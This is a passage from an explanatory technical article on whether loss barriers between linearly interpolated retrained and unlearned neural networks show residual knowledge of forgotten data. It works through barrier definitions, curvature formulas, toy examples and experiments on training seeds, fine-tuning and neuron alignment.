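# Linear mode connectivity between retrained and unlearned networks: what a loss barrier shows about residual knowledge

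## Unlearning, retraining and the straight line between two networks

Machine unlearning modifies a trained model so that it behaves as though certain data had never been part of its training. Much of the early interest came from privacy law, particularly the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Deleting someone's records from a database achieves little if a neural network trained on those records can still reproduce them. It is hard to tell from a network's answers alone whether unlearning has worked, so one proposed check uses its weights, the numbers it learned during training. The check mixes the weights of the unlearned network with those of a second network that never trained on the data, in steadily changing proportions, and tests whether the mixtures still work. If some of them fail, there is a "barrier" between the two networks, which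 might be taken as a sign that the unlearned network still carries traces of the data.

A neural network turns an input into an output by way of a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. The small image classifier ResNet-20, in the version that Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained, has about 274,000 of them, and one can picture the trained network as a single point in a space with that many dimensions. The loss measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. For weights w and examples s₁ to sₙ,

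L(w) = (1/n) × [ℓ(w, s₁) + … + ℓ(w, sₙ)],

where ℓ is the penalty on one example. For a classifier the usual penalty is close to zero when the network gives the correct label a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training lowers the loss in small steps. Each step uses a random handful of examples, hence the name stochastic gradient descent. The starting weights are usually random too, so two runs on identical data end at different points.

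### The network that never saw the data

Unlearning splits the training data into a forget set, which holds the examples to remove, and a retain set, which holds everything else. The original model is trained on both sets. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. The unlearned model is the original model after a procedure has changed its weights to remove the forget set's influence.

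Retraining without the forget set is the reference for success because the forget set cannot influence the result. It takes far too much computation for routine use because, as Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues point out in *From Dormant to Deleted*, every deletion request requires a new training run. Approximate methods start from the original model and aim for a similar result with much less computation. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, describe a common approach in which the original is trained further so that its loss falls on the retain set and rises on the forget set. GradDiff does this directly by minimising the retain loss minus the forget loss. Other methods give the forget examples random labels, or fine-tune on the retain set with a penalty on large weights and rely on the forget set's influence fading.

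Raising the forget loss only roughly approximates the goal of matching a retrained model, because a retrained model can still classify many images in the forget set correctly. Siddiqui and colleagues worked with CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and left out 500 pictures of aeroplanes. When those pictures were typical or randomly chosen, the retrained network classified nearly all of them correctly, because it had learned about aeroplanes from the other 4,500. When they were atypical, it was right less than half the time. An unlearned network that gets every typical aeroplane wrong therefore has too high a forget loss to match a retrained one.

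What unlearning in this classic sense has to remove, according to Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, is only the additional knowledge that exists because the network trained on the forget set. For a single example they use a memorisation score, due to the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman:

memorisation = Pr[correct, with the example in training] − Pr[correct, with the example left out].

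The probabilities are taken over repeated training runs. A photograph of a cat labeled "chair" scores high, because a network will give that answer only if it trained on that picture. A correctly labeled photograph of an ordinary cat scores close to zero.

Residual knowledge is influence of the forget set that remains in the weights, whether or not it shows in the model's ordinary outputs. An unlearned model can match the retrained one on forget-set accuracy and still differ from it in ways that ordinary questions don't reveal. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, use the term in a narrower sense tied to outputs. They alter a forget image imperceptibly and look for cases where the unlearned network still classifies it correctly and the retrained network does not. On CIFAR-10, with alterations of size about 0.03, over 7% of the forget images showed the effect. A relearning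 test instead fine-tunes the unlearned model briefly and compares how fast the forgotten material returns with how fast a retrained model acquires it.

### Untraining and unlearning

A forget set can contain everything someone wants removed, as when a user withdraws their photographs, or only a few examples of it. Someone who wants a language model to lose its knowledge of weapons, or an image generator to lose an artistic style, cannot list every relevant example. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that these are different problems that share a name. They call removing the influence of particular examples "untraining", and reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole behaviour or concept that the examples represent.

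Untraining aims to match a network trained without the forget set, S, whereas unlearning, in the strict sense, aims to match one trained without S-full, the complete set of training examples that show the concept. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dataset of shapes and a forget set of two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the network still classifies the two circles correctly, because many other circles remain in the data, but it fails on the star. After unlearning the concepts of circle and star, it fails on all of them. If the forget set holds only examples that the network never memorised, perfect untraining leaves the network unchanged, while unlearning the concept still requires a large change.

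This determines which network should be at the other end of the line in the interpolation check. A network retrained without only S may still have a dangerous capability, so it is a poor reference for judging whether that capability is gone. With large language models, the right reference may be impossible to obtain, because researchers often build on a pretrained model whose training data they neither control nor know. Their forget set may not even have been part of that data. Siddiqui and colleagues chose small image classifiers partly because the forget set is definite there and retraining was feasible. Most of the literature calls both aims "unlearning", but a check that needs a retrained endpoint suits untraining much better.

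Even with the right data left out, retraining does not produce one particular network. The formal definition that Triantafillou and colleagues take from earlier work allows for this. An unlearning procedure succeeds, up to small tolerances ε and δ, if for every region R of weight space

Pr[retrained model in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model in R] + δ,

and the same holds with the two models swapped. When both tolerances are zero, the two procedures land in every region equally often. The definition thus compares two clouds of points, whereas a straight line joins one point from each. Two networks retrained on the same retain set with different random seeds are also two separate points, and neither has anything to forget. The barriers between such pairs form the retrain-to-retrain baseline, the natural thing to hold an unlearned model's barrier against.

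### Moving along the line

Linear interpolation itself is simple.

1. Take two networks A and B with the same architecture, so that every weight in A has a counterpart in B.
2. Choose a grid of values of t between 0 and 1.
3. For each t, build a new network with weights (1 − t)A + tB. A weight of 0.8 in A and −0.2 in B becomes 0.55 at t = 0.25.
4. Set the batch-normalisation statistics of the new network, if it has any.
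5. With no further training, measure loss and accuracy separately on the retain set, the forget set and a test set of fresh examples, and plot each against t.

The grids are fairly coarse. Frankle and colleagues used 30 evenly spaced values, and Cheng and Amiri used 16. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, found that for pairs of ordinarily trained networks, the barrier measured at the midpoint alone differed by less than 0.0001 from the one found by searching the whole line. But unlearned and retrained networks are produced differently, so the curve between them need not peak in the middle. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, took 25 points per line and found that accuracy can rise slightly near each end before it drops. The rise was about 0.2 percentage points for the widest networks in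 their main comparison.

Step 4 often gets too little care. Many image classifiers contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each internal signal to a standard mean and spread. During training, these layers compute the mean and spread from the current batch of examples; afterwards they use stored values. A mixed network has no stored values of its own, so Siddiqui and colleagues interpolate those of the two endpoints along with the weights. This can go wrong, though it seems natural, and *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) explains why.

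If a first-layer signal has variance V in both A and B, and the two versions have correlation r, the network halfway along the line has the average of the two signals, with variance V(1 + r)/2. Jordan and colleagues report a typical r of about 0.4, which gives a variance of 0.7V, even after permutation alignment, which reorders one network's hidden neurons to match the other's without changing its function. This loss of variance tends to compound from layer to layer, until signals deep in the network hardly vary from one input to the next. Averaging the variances stored in A and B doesn't account for the loss, because the average of V and V is still V. The remedy is to pass training data through the mixed network and recompute its statistics, for which about 5,000 examples suffice. For one aligned pair of wide ResNet-20s, the correction used by Jordan and colleagues, a generalised form of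 resetting the batch-normalisation statistics, raised test accuracy at the midpoint from 32.3% to 94.4%.

A good part of a measured barrier can therefore come from this one layer type, and two laboratories that treat it differently can get different barriers from the same networks. However, Jordan and colleagues concede that rescaling takes the mixed network off the strict straight line, which is an argument against using it. Reporting both the corrected and uncorrected curves avoids having to choose.

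### Three reference levels for a barrier

A loss barrier is the rise in loss along the line above a reference level that the two endpoints set. Write L(t) for the loss at position t, so that L(0) is the loss of A and L(1) the loss of B. Frankle and colleagues measure from the mean of the endpoints (they work with the error rate, but the formula carries over to loss):

barrier above the mean = max L(t) − ½[L(0) + L(1)].

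Cheng and Amiri, when they put numbers on their curves, measure from whichever endpoint does worse:

barrier above the worse endpoint = max L(t) − max{L(0), L(1)}.

Entezari and colleagues measure from the straight line that joins the two endpoint losses, a reference level that moves with t:

barrier above the joining line = max {L(t) − [(1 − t)L(0) + tL(1)]}.

If the endpoints have equal losses, the three formulas give the same barrier. Suppose instead that the endpoint losses are 0.10 and 0.50, and that the loss peaks at 0.60 at t = 0.75. The first formula subtracts the mean endpoint loss, 0.30, from the peak and gives a barrier of 0.30. The second subtracts the higher endpoint loss, 0.50, and gives 0.10. The third uses the largest gap between the loss curve and the straight line joining the endpoint losses. At t = 0.75 that line is at 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.40, so the barrier is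 0.20, provided the gap is not larger somewhere else. The table adds two other curves with the same endpoints.

| Loss curve from 0.10 to 0.50 | Above the mean | Above the worse endpoint | Above the joining line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaks at 0.60 at t = 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Rises in a straight line | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Climbs to 0.50 by t = 0.25, then stays flat | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 |

Entezari and colleagues prefer their version because a loss that changes steadily from one endpoint's value to the other's, as in the middle row, should not count as an obstacle. The mean-based formula always gives at least half the difference between the endpoint losses, so Kiss and colleagues state it only for networks with roughly equal losses. Measuring from the worse endpoint can instead miss an obstacle. In the bottom row, the loss climbs steeply, but this measure gives zero because the loss never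 passes 0.50.

Two networks are linearly mode connected when the barrier between them is close to zero. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) follows this usage, with the barrier defined by Entezari and colleagues. The threshold for "close" is a convention, and Frankle and colleagues accept anything under 2 percentage points of error to allow for noise. Linearly connected networks lie in the same basin, a region of weight space where straight lines between good solutions stay at low loss.

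Loss and accuracy can also give different impressions of the same line. *Improving Model Fusion by Training-time Neuron Alignment with Fixed Neuron Anchors* (2024) adds an accuracy barrier, which stays between 0 and 1, because a loss barrier has no upper bound. A single maximum also leaves out the rest of the curve. *Git Re-Basin* (2022), by Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, shows a line with a positive barrier on which some of the mixed networks have lower loss than either endpoint. Cheng and Amiri supplement the maximum with a "mean barrier", the average excess over the worse endpoint along the line. It does not use the mean of the two endpoints.

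### When the endpoints differ on the forget set

On the retain set, two competent networks have similar losses, so the choice of formula matters little. On the forget set the losses can be far apart, because the retrained model's loss depends on how well it generalizes and the unlearned model's depends on how far the unlearning procedure pushed it. If the retrained model's loss is 0.5, the unlearned model's is 4.5, and the loss changes linearly between them, the mean-based formula gives a barrier of 2.0 and the other two give none. That 2.0 comes entirely from the unlearning method overshooting the retrained model's loss, so it is not evidence of hidden structure between the networks.

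There is also the question of which direction counts as bad. Cheng and Amiri define connectivity first for two unlearned models, both of which should have high loss on the forget set. A barrier on the retain set is, as usual, a rise in loss above the joining line. On the forget set they turn the sign around, so that a barrier is a fall in loss below it. The reasoning is sound for that pair: if neither endpoint does well on the forgotten data and a mixture of them does, something has come back along the way. (Their numerical scores are a different quantity again, since they average over several forget-set metrics and measure from the worse endpoint.)

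Because of this reversal, a mixed network that has broken down passes the forget-set condition easily, since its loss is high on everything. The same failure appears as a barrier on the retain set, so a forget-set curve means little without the retain-set curve. The convention also fits less well when one endpoint is a retrained model. That model may classify many forget examples correctly through generalisation, as with the typical aeroplanes, so forget loss can dip near its end of the line without any memory of the forget set.

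### Retrained or original at the other end

Researchers draw the line from the unlearned model to one of two other models, and they interpret a barrier in opposite ways depending on which one they use. A barrier between the unlearned and retrained models is a bad sign, because the unlearned model was meant to resemble the retrained one. Cheng and Amiri found smooth lines between these two models for only one of the methods they tested, and they conclude that most approximate unlearning works through mechanisms distinct from retraining. Their finding does not establish whether those mechanisms leave knowledge behind.

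A barrier between the original and unlearned models is a good sign, because it suggests that unlearning has moved the network properly away from its starting point. Siddiqui and colleagues take this view, having found a barrier between the original and retrained models but none between the original and the models produced by several unlearning methods whose forgetting was easy to undo. This comparison is easy to confuse with the one between the unlearned and retrained models. Siddiqui and colleagues introduce their analysis as the latter, but the lines they plot run from the original model to each of the other two.

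The comparisons also differ in how much compute they need. Anyone who has carried out the unlearning and kept the old weights can test the line to the original model. Testing the line to a retrained model requires the training run that approximate methods exist to avoid, so it is largely confined to research on models small enough to retrain. The first comparison can't replace the second, because a method that moves the weights far from the original will tend to create a barrier without necessarily bringing them close to a retrained network.

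## What a barrier means mathematically

A barrier can be evidence about forgotten data only if those data help explain why the loss rises between two networks. An exact expression for the rise follows from calculus and holds for any two networks with the same architecture, however they were trained.

### Curvature along the line

Let D = B − A be the list of differences between the two networks' weights, so that the network at position t has weights A + tD. Plotted against t, the loss L(t) is an ordinary curve. Its second derivative, or curvature, is positive where the curve bends upwards like the bottom of a bowl and negative where it bends downwards like the top of a hill. In terms of the weights,

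L″(t) = DᵀH(t)D,

where H(t), the Hessian, is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to every pair of weights, taken at position t. Multiplying by D on both sides keeps only the curvature in the direction of travel and scales it by the squared distance between the networks.

Let E(t) be the excess of the loss over the joining line at t, so that the barrier above the joining line is the largest value of E. To write E in terms of curvature, start from Taylor's theorem with the remainder as an integral:

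L(t) = L(0) + tL′(0) + ∫₀ᵗ (t − s) L″(s) ds.

Setting t = 1 gives an equation for the initial slope L′(0). Substituting that slope back and collecting terms leaves

E(t) = −∫₀¹ G(t, s) DᵀH(s)D ds,

where G(t, s) = s(1 − t) for s up to t, and t(1 − s) beyond.

For a fixed t, the graph of G is a triangle that is zero at both ends of the line and peaks at t(1 − t) when s = t, so curvature near t has the most weight. Because G is never negative and the integral has a minus sign in front, the excess can be positive only if the curvature is negative somewhere on the line. If the curvature is −k‖D‖² along the whole line, the excess peaks at the midpoint and the barrier is k‖D‖²/8. For the same k, doubling the distance between the two networks makes the barrier four times as high.

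The distance between two networks doesn't determine the barrier without the curvature along the line between them. Kiss and colleagues moved wide ResNet-20s towards random points that were as far away as an aligned partner network, and accuracy hardly changed. When the random points were five times as far away, accuracy held for a short stretch and then fell sharply. Curvature in other directions doesn't enter the formula. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reports that curvature rose in the middle of straight lines on which the loss stayed low. Since the loss barely changed, most of that extra curvature must have been in directions away from the line.

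Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, estimate the excess from the endpoints alone, as

E(t) ≈ ½t(1 − t) Dᵀ[tH(0) + (1 − t)H(1)]D.

The plus sign, which seems to contradict the exact formula, comes from assuming that both networks sit at minima of the loss. The slope is then zero at each end, so the curvature along the line averages zero, and negative curvature in between must balance any positive curvature at the ends. Steeper-sided minima thus tend to go with higher barriers. Singh and colleagues' toy landscape is (θ² − 1)², with minima at −1 and 1. Its second derivative is 8 at each minimum and −4 halfway between them, where the loss reaches 1. The estimate gives 4 for this barrier, so it is rough, although they found it reasonably close for pairs of trained networks. An unlearned model is often not at a minimum, because a method such as GradDiff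 raises the forget loss and stops partway. The exact formula does not require either network to be at a minimum.

The formula does not refer to the forget set. L can be computed on the forget set, and H then describes how the forget loss bends between the two networks. But H still depends only on the two networks' weights and the loss surface between them. What a network was trained on affects H only through its weights, which also depend on the random seed, the optimiser and other factors.

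### Where negative curvature comes from

Common penalties are convex in the network's output, meaning that they curve upwards like a bowl, so the negative curvature has to come from the network itself. For one example with output z(t), the chain rule gives

d²ℓ/dt² = (z′)ᵀ ℓ″(z) z′ + ℓ′(z) · z″.

*Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) also decomposes the Hessian, to study the line from a network's initial weights to its trained ones. If the penalty is convex, the first term is never negative. The second term is zero when the output changes at a constant rate along the line, because z″ is then zero. With a convex penalty, a barrier therefore requires the output's rate of change to vary along the line.

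Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, turn this into a bound. Take the mixed network's output at t, compare it with the same mixture of the two endpoint outputs, and let ξ(t) be the root-mean-square gap over the data. If the penalty is convex and changes by at most K per unit change in output, then

E(t) ≤ K × ξ(t).

The proof replaces the mixed network's output with the mixture of the endpoints' outputs, which changes the average loss by at most Kξ(t). Convexity puts the loss of that mixture at or below the line joining the endpoints' losses. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, meets both conditions. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) makes a similar argument for accuracy. If the outputs mix exactly, the mixed network is right on every example that both endpoints get right.

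Barriers depend on whether a network's output is linear in its weights, and an output that is linear in the input can still be non-linear in the weights. In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) trained networks without any non-linear units. With a single layer, the training problem is convex, and the error barriers were at most 0.12 percentage points. An eight-layer version still computes a linear function of its input, but its output contains products of weights from different layers. Pairs of these eight-layer networks trained with stochastic gradient descent at a moderate learning rate had a test barrier of 0.06 points. On the same task and data, pairs trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, had a barrier of 68 points at one learning rate and 74 at another.

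### A barrier with no difference in knowledge

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show a barrier between models that know exactly the same things. A ReLU unit passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Let

f(x) = ReLU(ux) + ReLU(vx),

with both output weights equal to 1. Network A has hidden weights (u, v) = (1, −1) and network B has (−1, 1). Both compute |x| for every possible input. In A the first neuron handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones, while in B they have exchanged roles.

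At position t the hidden weights are (1 − 2t, 2t − 1), and the mixed network computes |1 − 2t| × |x|. At the midpoint both weights are zero, so the output is zero as well. On the two examples x = 1 and x = −1, each with correct answer 1, the squared loss is:

| t | Mixed network computes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | \|x\| | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 \|x\| | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 \|x\| | 0.25 |
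| 1 | \|x\| | 0 |

The curvature formula gives the same barrier if we treat a sudden drop in slope as negative curvature concentrated at one point. The loss is 4t² up to the midpoint and 4(1 − t)² after it, so the curvature is 8 everywhere except at the midpoint, where both neurons switch from one kind of input to the other and the slope drops from 4 to −4. Weighted by G(½, s), the positive curvature contributes 8 × ⅛ = 1 and the drop contributes −8 × ¼ = −2, so the excess is −(1 − 2) = 1. Bürgin and colleagues note that a ReLU unit's only curvature is the kink at zero.

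If A is the retrained model and B the unlearned one, B contains nothing that A lacks, because it is A with its neurons in a different order. The order is not a trace of the forget set either. The usual ways of drawing initial weights treat all hidden neurons alike, and gradient-based training preserves that symmetry, so retraining is exactly as likely to end at B as at A. The example is tiny, but Jordan and colleagues observe that independently trained networks of ordinary size also typically have large barriers between them before alignment.

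Permutation alignment would remove this barrier by putting B's neurons back in A's order, but it can't remove every barrier between equivalent networks. Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, analyse a network with two weights in a chain and loss (1 − w₁w₂)². The weights (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) give the same function because both pairs have a product of 1. Halfway between them, the weights are (1.25, 1.25), the product is 1.5625 and the loss is about 0.32. Permutation alignment can't remove this barrier because the network has only one hidden neuron.

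If only one of those two weights moves, the loss is a parabola with no hill. The barrier appears when both move together. Adilova and colleagues saw something similar in ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, where averaging one layer at a time produced no barrier but averaging all the layers did.

### Residual knowledge with no barrier

For the opposite case, take a linear model with squared loss, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The retain set is the single example x = (1, 0) and the forget set is the single example x = (0, 1), both with correct answer 1. The retain example affects only w₁, and the forget example affects only w₂. Starting from zero weights, training on both examples ends at (1, 1), while retraining on the retain example alone ends at (1, 0). Suppose an unlearning method lowers w₂ from 1 to 0.6 and stops. The remaining 0.6 is entirely due to the forget example.

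| t | Weights | Retain loss | Forget loss | Joining line for forget loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (retrained) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0.3) | 0 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 1 (unlearned) | (1, 0.6) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Neither loss rises anywhere along this line, but whether there is a barrier on the forget set depends on the rule used. The path violates Cheng and Amiri's forget-set condition because the forget-set loss of 0.49 is below the joining line's 0.58. Their worse-endpoint score is zero here, and so is the mirror-image score, which measures any fall below the lower endpoint.

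A strictly convex loss falls below the straight line joining the losses of any two models whose outputs differ, whatever the reason for the difference, so a gap below that line does not by itself show residual knowledge. The retain example never changes w₂, so a model retrained from a starting value of 0.6 for w₂ instead of zero ends at (1, 0.6), the same weights as the unlearned model. The gap between the two retrained models is therefore identical to the gap between the unlearned model and the one retrained from zero, although neither retrained model ever trained on the forget example.

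The unlearned model's forget loss is too low, so this residual knowledge can be found without interpolation. A small change to the model hides it. Suppose we replace w₂ with a product uv and start from u = 0.1 and v = 0. Training on the forget example brings both factors close to 1, while retraining without it leaves them at 0.1 and 0. If the unlearning method then sets v to zero and leaves u near 1, v is zero everywhere on the line between the unlearned and retrained models. The two models and all their mixtures therefore give the same output on every input, so no definition of a barrier distinguishes them.

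A relearning test could distinguish the unlearned model from the retrained one. One small gradient step on the forget example changes v in proportion to u, and the output multiplies that change by u again, so the unlearned model's output moves about 100 times as far as the retrained model's.

### Models that stay near a shared starting point

Large networks can behave much like this linear model. For small changes around starting weights w₀, a network's output is approximately

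f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + J(x)(w − w₀),

where J(x) holds the first derivatives of the output with respect to the weights at w₀. The right-hand side may be a very complicated function of the input x, but it is linear in w. Suppose two networks start at w₀ and both finish inside a ball around it where the approximation is good. The straight line between them is inside the ball too. Outputs along the line change at a nearly constant rate, ξ(t) is close to zero, and with a convex penalty there can be almost no barrier above the joining line. No step of this argument depends on what either network learned. One could have memorised the forget set and the other never seen it.

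In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call this regime lazy training and trace it to a choice of scaling, often implicit, that lets a model fit its data while its weights hardly move. For very wide networks trained with a convex loss and a penalty on moving away from the starting weights, a theorem in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) bounds the gap between a network's outputs and those of its linear version. The bound shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the layer width.

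Bürgin and colleagues prove a related result for a ReLU layer in which both networks share large fixed weights. If the trained part is at most a fraction β of the fixed part, the outputs along the line differ from a linear mix of the two networks' outputs by an amount of order β^(3/2). When the trained part is small, most units stay on the same side of their kink all along the line, unlike in the |x| example, where both units switch sides.

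Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022), in *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 Large on positive film reviews and another on negative ones, then generated text from models interpolated between the two. The text's perplexity, which measures how improbable it is under a larger model, stayed stable along the whole line, and its sentiment shifted smoothly. They suggest lazy training from the shared pretrained weights as the reason, but did not establish it. Perplexity under another model also measures fluency rather than the loss on either set of reviews. Even so, the two copies differed in the kind of learned content that a barrier should reveal, and there was no barrier in perplexity.

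It is unclear how widely the argument applies in practice. Chizat and colleagues found that common convolutional image classifiers perform worse when training is lazy, so lazy training is unlikely to explain ordinary training from scratch. Fine-tuning can also leave the near-linear region. *Model soups* (2022), a study of averaging fine-tuned models, reports barriers between such models mainly at high learning rates, and the highest learning rates moved the weights far from their starting point.

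The learning rate is therefore a serious confounder when barriers are used to evaluate unlearning. If the retrained and unlearned models start from the same pretrained weights and both stay near them, the loss along the line between the models may be flat even though the unlearning removed very little. An aggressive method can produce a barrier just by moving the weights a long way.

### When a barrier would be evidence

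The |x| networks have a barrier and identical knowledge, so a barrier is not sufficient for residual knowledge. The linear model has residual knowledge and no rise in loss, so a barrier is not necessary either. The inference from one to the other is not a deduction, but it could still be good statistical evidence. Its strength depends on the ratio

Pr[barrier this large, given residual knowledge] / Pr[barrier this large, given none].

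Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of unlearned models with residual knowledge show a barrier of a certain size, and 10% of those without it do. Someone who starts at even odds and observes such a barrier should then be 90% confident that knowledge remains. If 80% of models without residual knowledge also show such a barrier, confidence should rise only from 50% to about 53%.

The ratio is high only if training randomness seldom produces a barrier that large between networks that never saw the forget set. The retrain-to-retrain baseline estimates how often it does, as long as both comparisons use the same neuron alignment, batch-normalisation treatment and reference level. But an unlearned model, unlike a retrained one, started from the original model and then went through a procedure that changed its weights, perhaps drastically. So one must also assume that the procedure seldom leaves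 a barrier when it succeeds, and comparing retrained networks with one another cannot test this.

For a barrier to indicate residual knowledge, that knowledge also has to affect the weights in a way that makes the outputs change nonlinearly along the line between the two networks. Cheng and Amiri treat stronger linear connectivity as a sign that two networks work by similar mechanisms. If they are right, and residual knowledge amounts to a difference in mechanism, that would connect residual knowledge to the barrier. But their claim is empirical and does not follow from the curvature formula.

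The absence of a barrier is evidence of successful unlearning only if residual knowledge would usually have produced one. The near-linear argument gives a reason to doubt that it would when the two models share a starting point. The comparison also requires both endpoints to perform well. Adilova and colleagues point out that when both perform badly, or one performs much worse than the other, the networks between them may perform badly even without a barrier.

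## Experiments on random seeds, shared starting points and neuron order

A loss barrier between a retrained and an unlearned network is weaker evidence of residual knowledge if barriers are also common between networks that have nothing to forget. Researchers have trained many pairs of such networks, mostly to study training rather than unlearning. In the simplest experiments, both networks have the same training data, so any barrier between them must come from something other than a difference in data.

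### Copying a network partway through training

Frankle and colleagues introduced the standard experiment, which they called instability analysis. They trained a network for k steps, copied it, and finished training both copies on the same data, but with different random data orders and image alterations. Then they measured the barrier between the two finished copies, which differed only because of the randomness after step k. They repeated this for nine combinations of starting weights and data order, and called a network stable if the average barrier was below their 2-point threshold.

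With k = 0 the copies share only their random starting weights. LeNet, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, was the only one that passed. For the four larger image classifiers, error along the line rose to the level of random guessing, on the training data as well as the test data. Copies made somewhat later did stay connected:

| Network | Training data | Stable if copied at | Share of training done |
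|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (large photo collection) | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The table shows results for test error. When measured by training error, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any copying point tested.

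Frankle and colleagues tested whether copies made late in training have lower barriers only because they have less time to drift apart. They trained every pair of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 copies for a full-length run after the split, restarting the learning rate schedule. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the first experiment, so they depend on the state of the network when the runs separate.

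A retrained model starts from scratch, so it can share only its initialization (step 0) with the original model. For a ResNet-20 trained by this recipe, the barrier between the original and retrained models should reach the level of random guessing even if the forget set were empty. The barrier between the retrained model and an unlearned model that has stayed close to the original should also reach that level.

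The copying points in the table depend on the training recipe as well as the architecture. To measure the recipe's effect, Altıntaş and colleagues started from a network with one hidden layer and changed one thing at a time, comparing two runs from the same starting weights. On MNIST, the test barrier was 0.05 percentage points with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and 2.86 points with Adam at a high learning rate. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first 10 of 200 epochs (warm-up) reduced the Adam barrier to 0.23 points.

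Further experiments tested which feature of convolutional networks makes them prone to barriers. Unlike in a plain network, each hidden unit receives only a small patch of the image, and units at different positions share the same weights. Sharing the weights harmed connectivity, but restricting units to patches did not. A small attention-based network also had barriers, but these disappeared at a lower learning rate. Harder datasets gave higher barriers relative to the networks' accuracy and a wider gap between training and test barriers. Two teams could apply the same unlearning method to the same data and get different barriers because only one of them used warm-up.

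### Copies of a pretrained network

Fine-tuning extends the idea of a late copying point, because the copies share a complete training run on another dataset. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on chest X-rays and on collections of photographs, clip art and quick sketches. For each task they compared two fine-tuned copies with two networks trained on that task from random weights.

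The fine-tuned copies had no barrier between them, and some mixtures of their weights did slightly better than either copy. The networks trained from scratch had clear barriers between them, even when both runs began from the same random weights. The fine-tuned pairs also made similar mistakes, and their internal features were much more similar than those of pairs trained from scratch. In an early block of layers in the X-ray networks, a similarity score from 0 to 1 was 0.82 for the fine-tuned pair and 0.009 for the pair trained from scratch.

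The fine-tuned copies were also closer together in weight space than the networks trained from scratch, but this doesn't seem to fully explain why they had no barrier. On photographs, the distance was about 193 between fine-tuned copies and 815 between networks trained from scratch. On chest X-rays, the difference was much smaller, 200 against 255, yet only the pair trained from scratch had a barrier. Neyshabur and colleagues even found a small barrier between the best and final checkpoints of a single X-ray run from scratch. Further training on the same data can evidently create a barrier between earlier and later versions of the same network.

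The linear connectivity between fine-tuned copies supports the earlier concern that an unlearned model and a retrained one may be connected without a loss barrier only because they share pretraining.

### Putting the neurons in a matching order

Two networks trained from different random weights usually have their hidden neurons in unrelated orders. In the |x| example, reordering two neurons created a barrier without changing what the network computes. *Git Re-Basin* counts about 10^3498 orderings that give the same function for a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons each.

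Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that neuron order accounts for nearly all the barriers between ordinarily trained networks. They proposed that if networks are wide enough, with enough neurons per layer, most solutions that stochastic gradient descent finds can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of them. *Model Merging* (2026) describes this as connectivity that "may be hidden rather than absent". In early tests, Entezari and colleagues searched for good orderings by simulated annealing, a guided form of trial and error. They came close to a zero barrier for very wide networks on MNIST, but the barriers became large in networks with more than a few layers.

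#### How matching works

There are too many orderings to try them all, so Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa developed faster methods in *Git Re-Basin*. One of them, activation matching, feeds the same training examples to both networks and records how each neuron responds. It then pairs the neurons of A with those of B so that the sum of their correlations is as high as possible. The pairs have to be chosen together. Suppose A's first neuron correlates 0.9 with B's first and 0.8 with B's second, while A's second neuron correlates 0.8 with B's first and 0.1 with B's second. Taking the best single match first gives a total of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, but choosing the other two pairs gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. Pairing the neurons in each layer is an assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly and quickly.

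Weight matching uses no data. It searches for the ordering of B's neurons that brings B's weights as close as possible to A's. Reordering one layer changes both its incoming and outgoing weights, so the layers can't be treated separately, and the exact problem is computationally intractable for networks of more than two layers. The algorithm in *Git Re-Basin* therefore solves the assignment problem one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. This takes seconds to a few minutes. A third method learns the ordering by directly reducing the loss at the midpoint. It worked best but required much more computation.

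#### Width, and what matching leaves behind

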